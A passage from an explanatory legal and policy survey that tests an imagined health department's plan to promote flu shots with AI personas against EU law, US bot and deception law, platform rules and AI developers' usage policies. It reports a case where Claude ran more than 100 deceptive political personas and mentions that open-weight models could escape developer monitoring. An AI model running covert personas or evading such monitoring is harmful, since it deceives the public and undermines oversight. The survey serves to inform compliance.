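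Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks," including threats to public health and risks from fake or automated use of their services. One way to reduce these risks is to prominently mark realistic false images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them. A large platform would have reason to investigate the forty residents, but the department would not break the Digital Services Act by creating them.

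### American law

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Forty bots promoting free flu shots fall outside the law because they aren't selling anything or trying to influence a vote. The law could apply if a pharmacy chain used the same bots to sell shots, or if the town used them to win a referendum on clinic funding. In either case, anyone who clearly discloses the bot would not violate the law.

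Several newer state laws also require disclosure, but most concern businesses or particular kinds of chatbot. A 2025 Maine law forbids businesses to let a chatbot mislead consumers into thinking it is human. New York has regulated companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship, since November 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. An agent that only answers questions about flu would probably not count as a companion, but one that befriended lonely residents over the winter might.

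A California law on medical messages is closer to the town's plan. Since January 2025, clinics and doctors' offices that use AI to write to patients about their clinical information have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't cover appointment reminders or messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, so some state rules may not last.

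The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. Invented residents fit that definition well, but the FTC's authority mostly covers businesses and probably doesn't reach a town department that gives out free vaccines. A company that built the personas and earned a fee for each booking would face more legal risk. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned businesses from creating or selling testimonials by people who don't exist.

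Congress also forbids federal agencies to spend money on covert propaganda. In 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a message supporting clean water and used an online service to have 980 people post it at the same moment, to a combined audience of about 1.8 million. Although these people were real and had agreed to post it, the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2015 that this was covert propaganda, because the message didn't tell readers that the agency had written it. The restriction doesn't apply to a town spending its own money, but a department that gives Ruth a script to post would be doing much the same thing as the EPA.

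The Constitution limits how far lawmakers can extend these rules. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The government can still punish lies told to get money, which makes commercial deception much easier to regulate than a charity's false claims about neighbors and vaccines. The Court has also protected anonymous leaflets, so a law requiring every political or charitable bot to name its owner could face a challenge. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was.

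These protections help a charity more than they help the department, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government. A town generally can't use it to avoid following its own state's rules on honest communication.

Federal research rules don't cover most company experiments. The main regulation, the Common Rule, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that spends its own money. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company that compares two feeds only to improve its product may not be doing research in the legal sense. The same may be true of a town that compares two letters. Maryland is unusual in requiring all research with people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it.

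### Platform rules

Platforms have stricter rules than most governments because they can forbid fake accounts without proving that anyone was harmed. Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which people use fake accounts to manipulate public debate. It says it judges accounts by how they behave, regardless of who runs them or whether their posts are true. Government ties don't exempt a network from the ban, and in 2022 Meta removed 39 Facebook accounts and 26 Instagram accounts from a network that it linked to people associated with the US military.

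X also bans networks of fake accounts, and its developer policy requires bots to make clear what they are and who is responsible for them. TikTok bans covert influence operations and requires labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video. Reddit allows many bots but lets communities set their own rules, as Change My View did when it banned AI-generated comments. None of these companies' published rules makes an exception for fake accounts that serve a good cause.

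The rules allow many kinds of honest campaigning. The department can run a page in its own name, and residents can post about their own flu shots during a public flu week. The department should let residents write their own posts, though, because many accounts posting the same text can look like spam.

### What AI developers forbid

The department would also have to follow the rules of whichever company supplies its language model. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to manipulate people, deceive them or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also forbid giving individual medical advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

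Anthropic's usage policy, as updated in September 2025, requires chatbots and agents that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI. It also forbids political campaigns that misrepresent their source or size. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant emotional appeals. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

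Anthropic can adjust some of its restrictions for selected government customers, but when it introduced this policy in 2024, it said its ban on disinformation campaigns would stay. A health department therefore couldn't expect special permission to create fictional residents.

Google comes closest to allowing an exception for a prosocial aim. Its December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids passing off AI content as purely human work in order to deceive people, but lets Google make exceptions when substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms. A health department could argue that more vaccinations are such a benefit, but Google would decide whether to grant the exception.

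Developers sometimes enforce these rules. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media for several clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should like, share or ignore other people's posts. A campaign could avoid the developer's monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the law and the platforms' rules would still apply.

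### Three versions of the campaign

Suppose the department is choosing between three versions of its campaign, all offering free shots. In the open version, one account labeled as the department's AI shares facts that a doctor has checked. In the unlabeled version, an account with an ordinary person's name shares the same facts and answers questions, without revealing that it is an AI or who runs it. In the version with fake residents, forty such accounts with AI-made photos falsely claim to have had the shot. The table assumes the town is in the EU for the European rules and in California for the American ones.

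| Rule | Open | Unlabeled | Fake residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Lawful persuasion | Probably outside the ban, since serious harm is unlikely | Deceptive, but probably outside the ban for the same reason |
| EU disclosure duties | Complies | Violates them | Violates them, and the photos also need labels |
| Digital Services Act | No duty on the department | No duty on the department, but a large platform must manage the risk of hidden bots | Same, with more reason for the platform to act |
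| California bot law | Complies | Doesn't apply, because the bot isn't selling anything or seeking votes | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| California law on medical messages | Complies if messages to patients explain how to reach a person | Violates it if a clinic's agent discusses patients' clinical information | Same |
| FTC rules on deception | No deception | Probably can't reach the department, but might reach a paid vendor | Same, with a stronger case against the vendor |
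| Common Rule | Applies only to research with federal involvement | Same | Same |
| Meta's and X's rules | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI developers' policies | Allowed, with a professional involved in any individual medical advice | Anthropic forbids it, and OpenAI and Google forbid it if it deceives people | All three forbid it, unless Google makes an exception |
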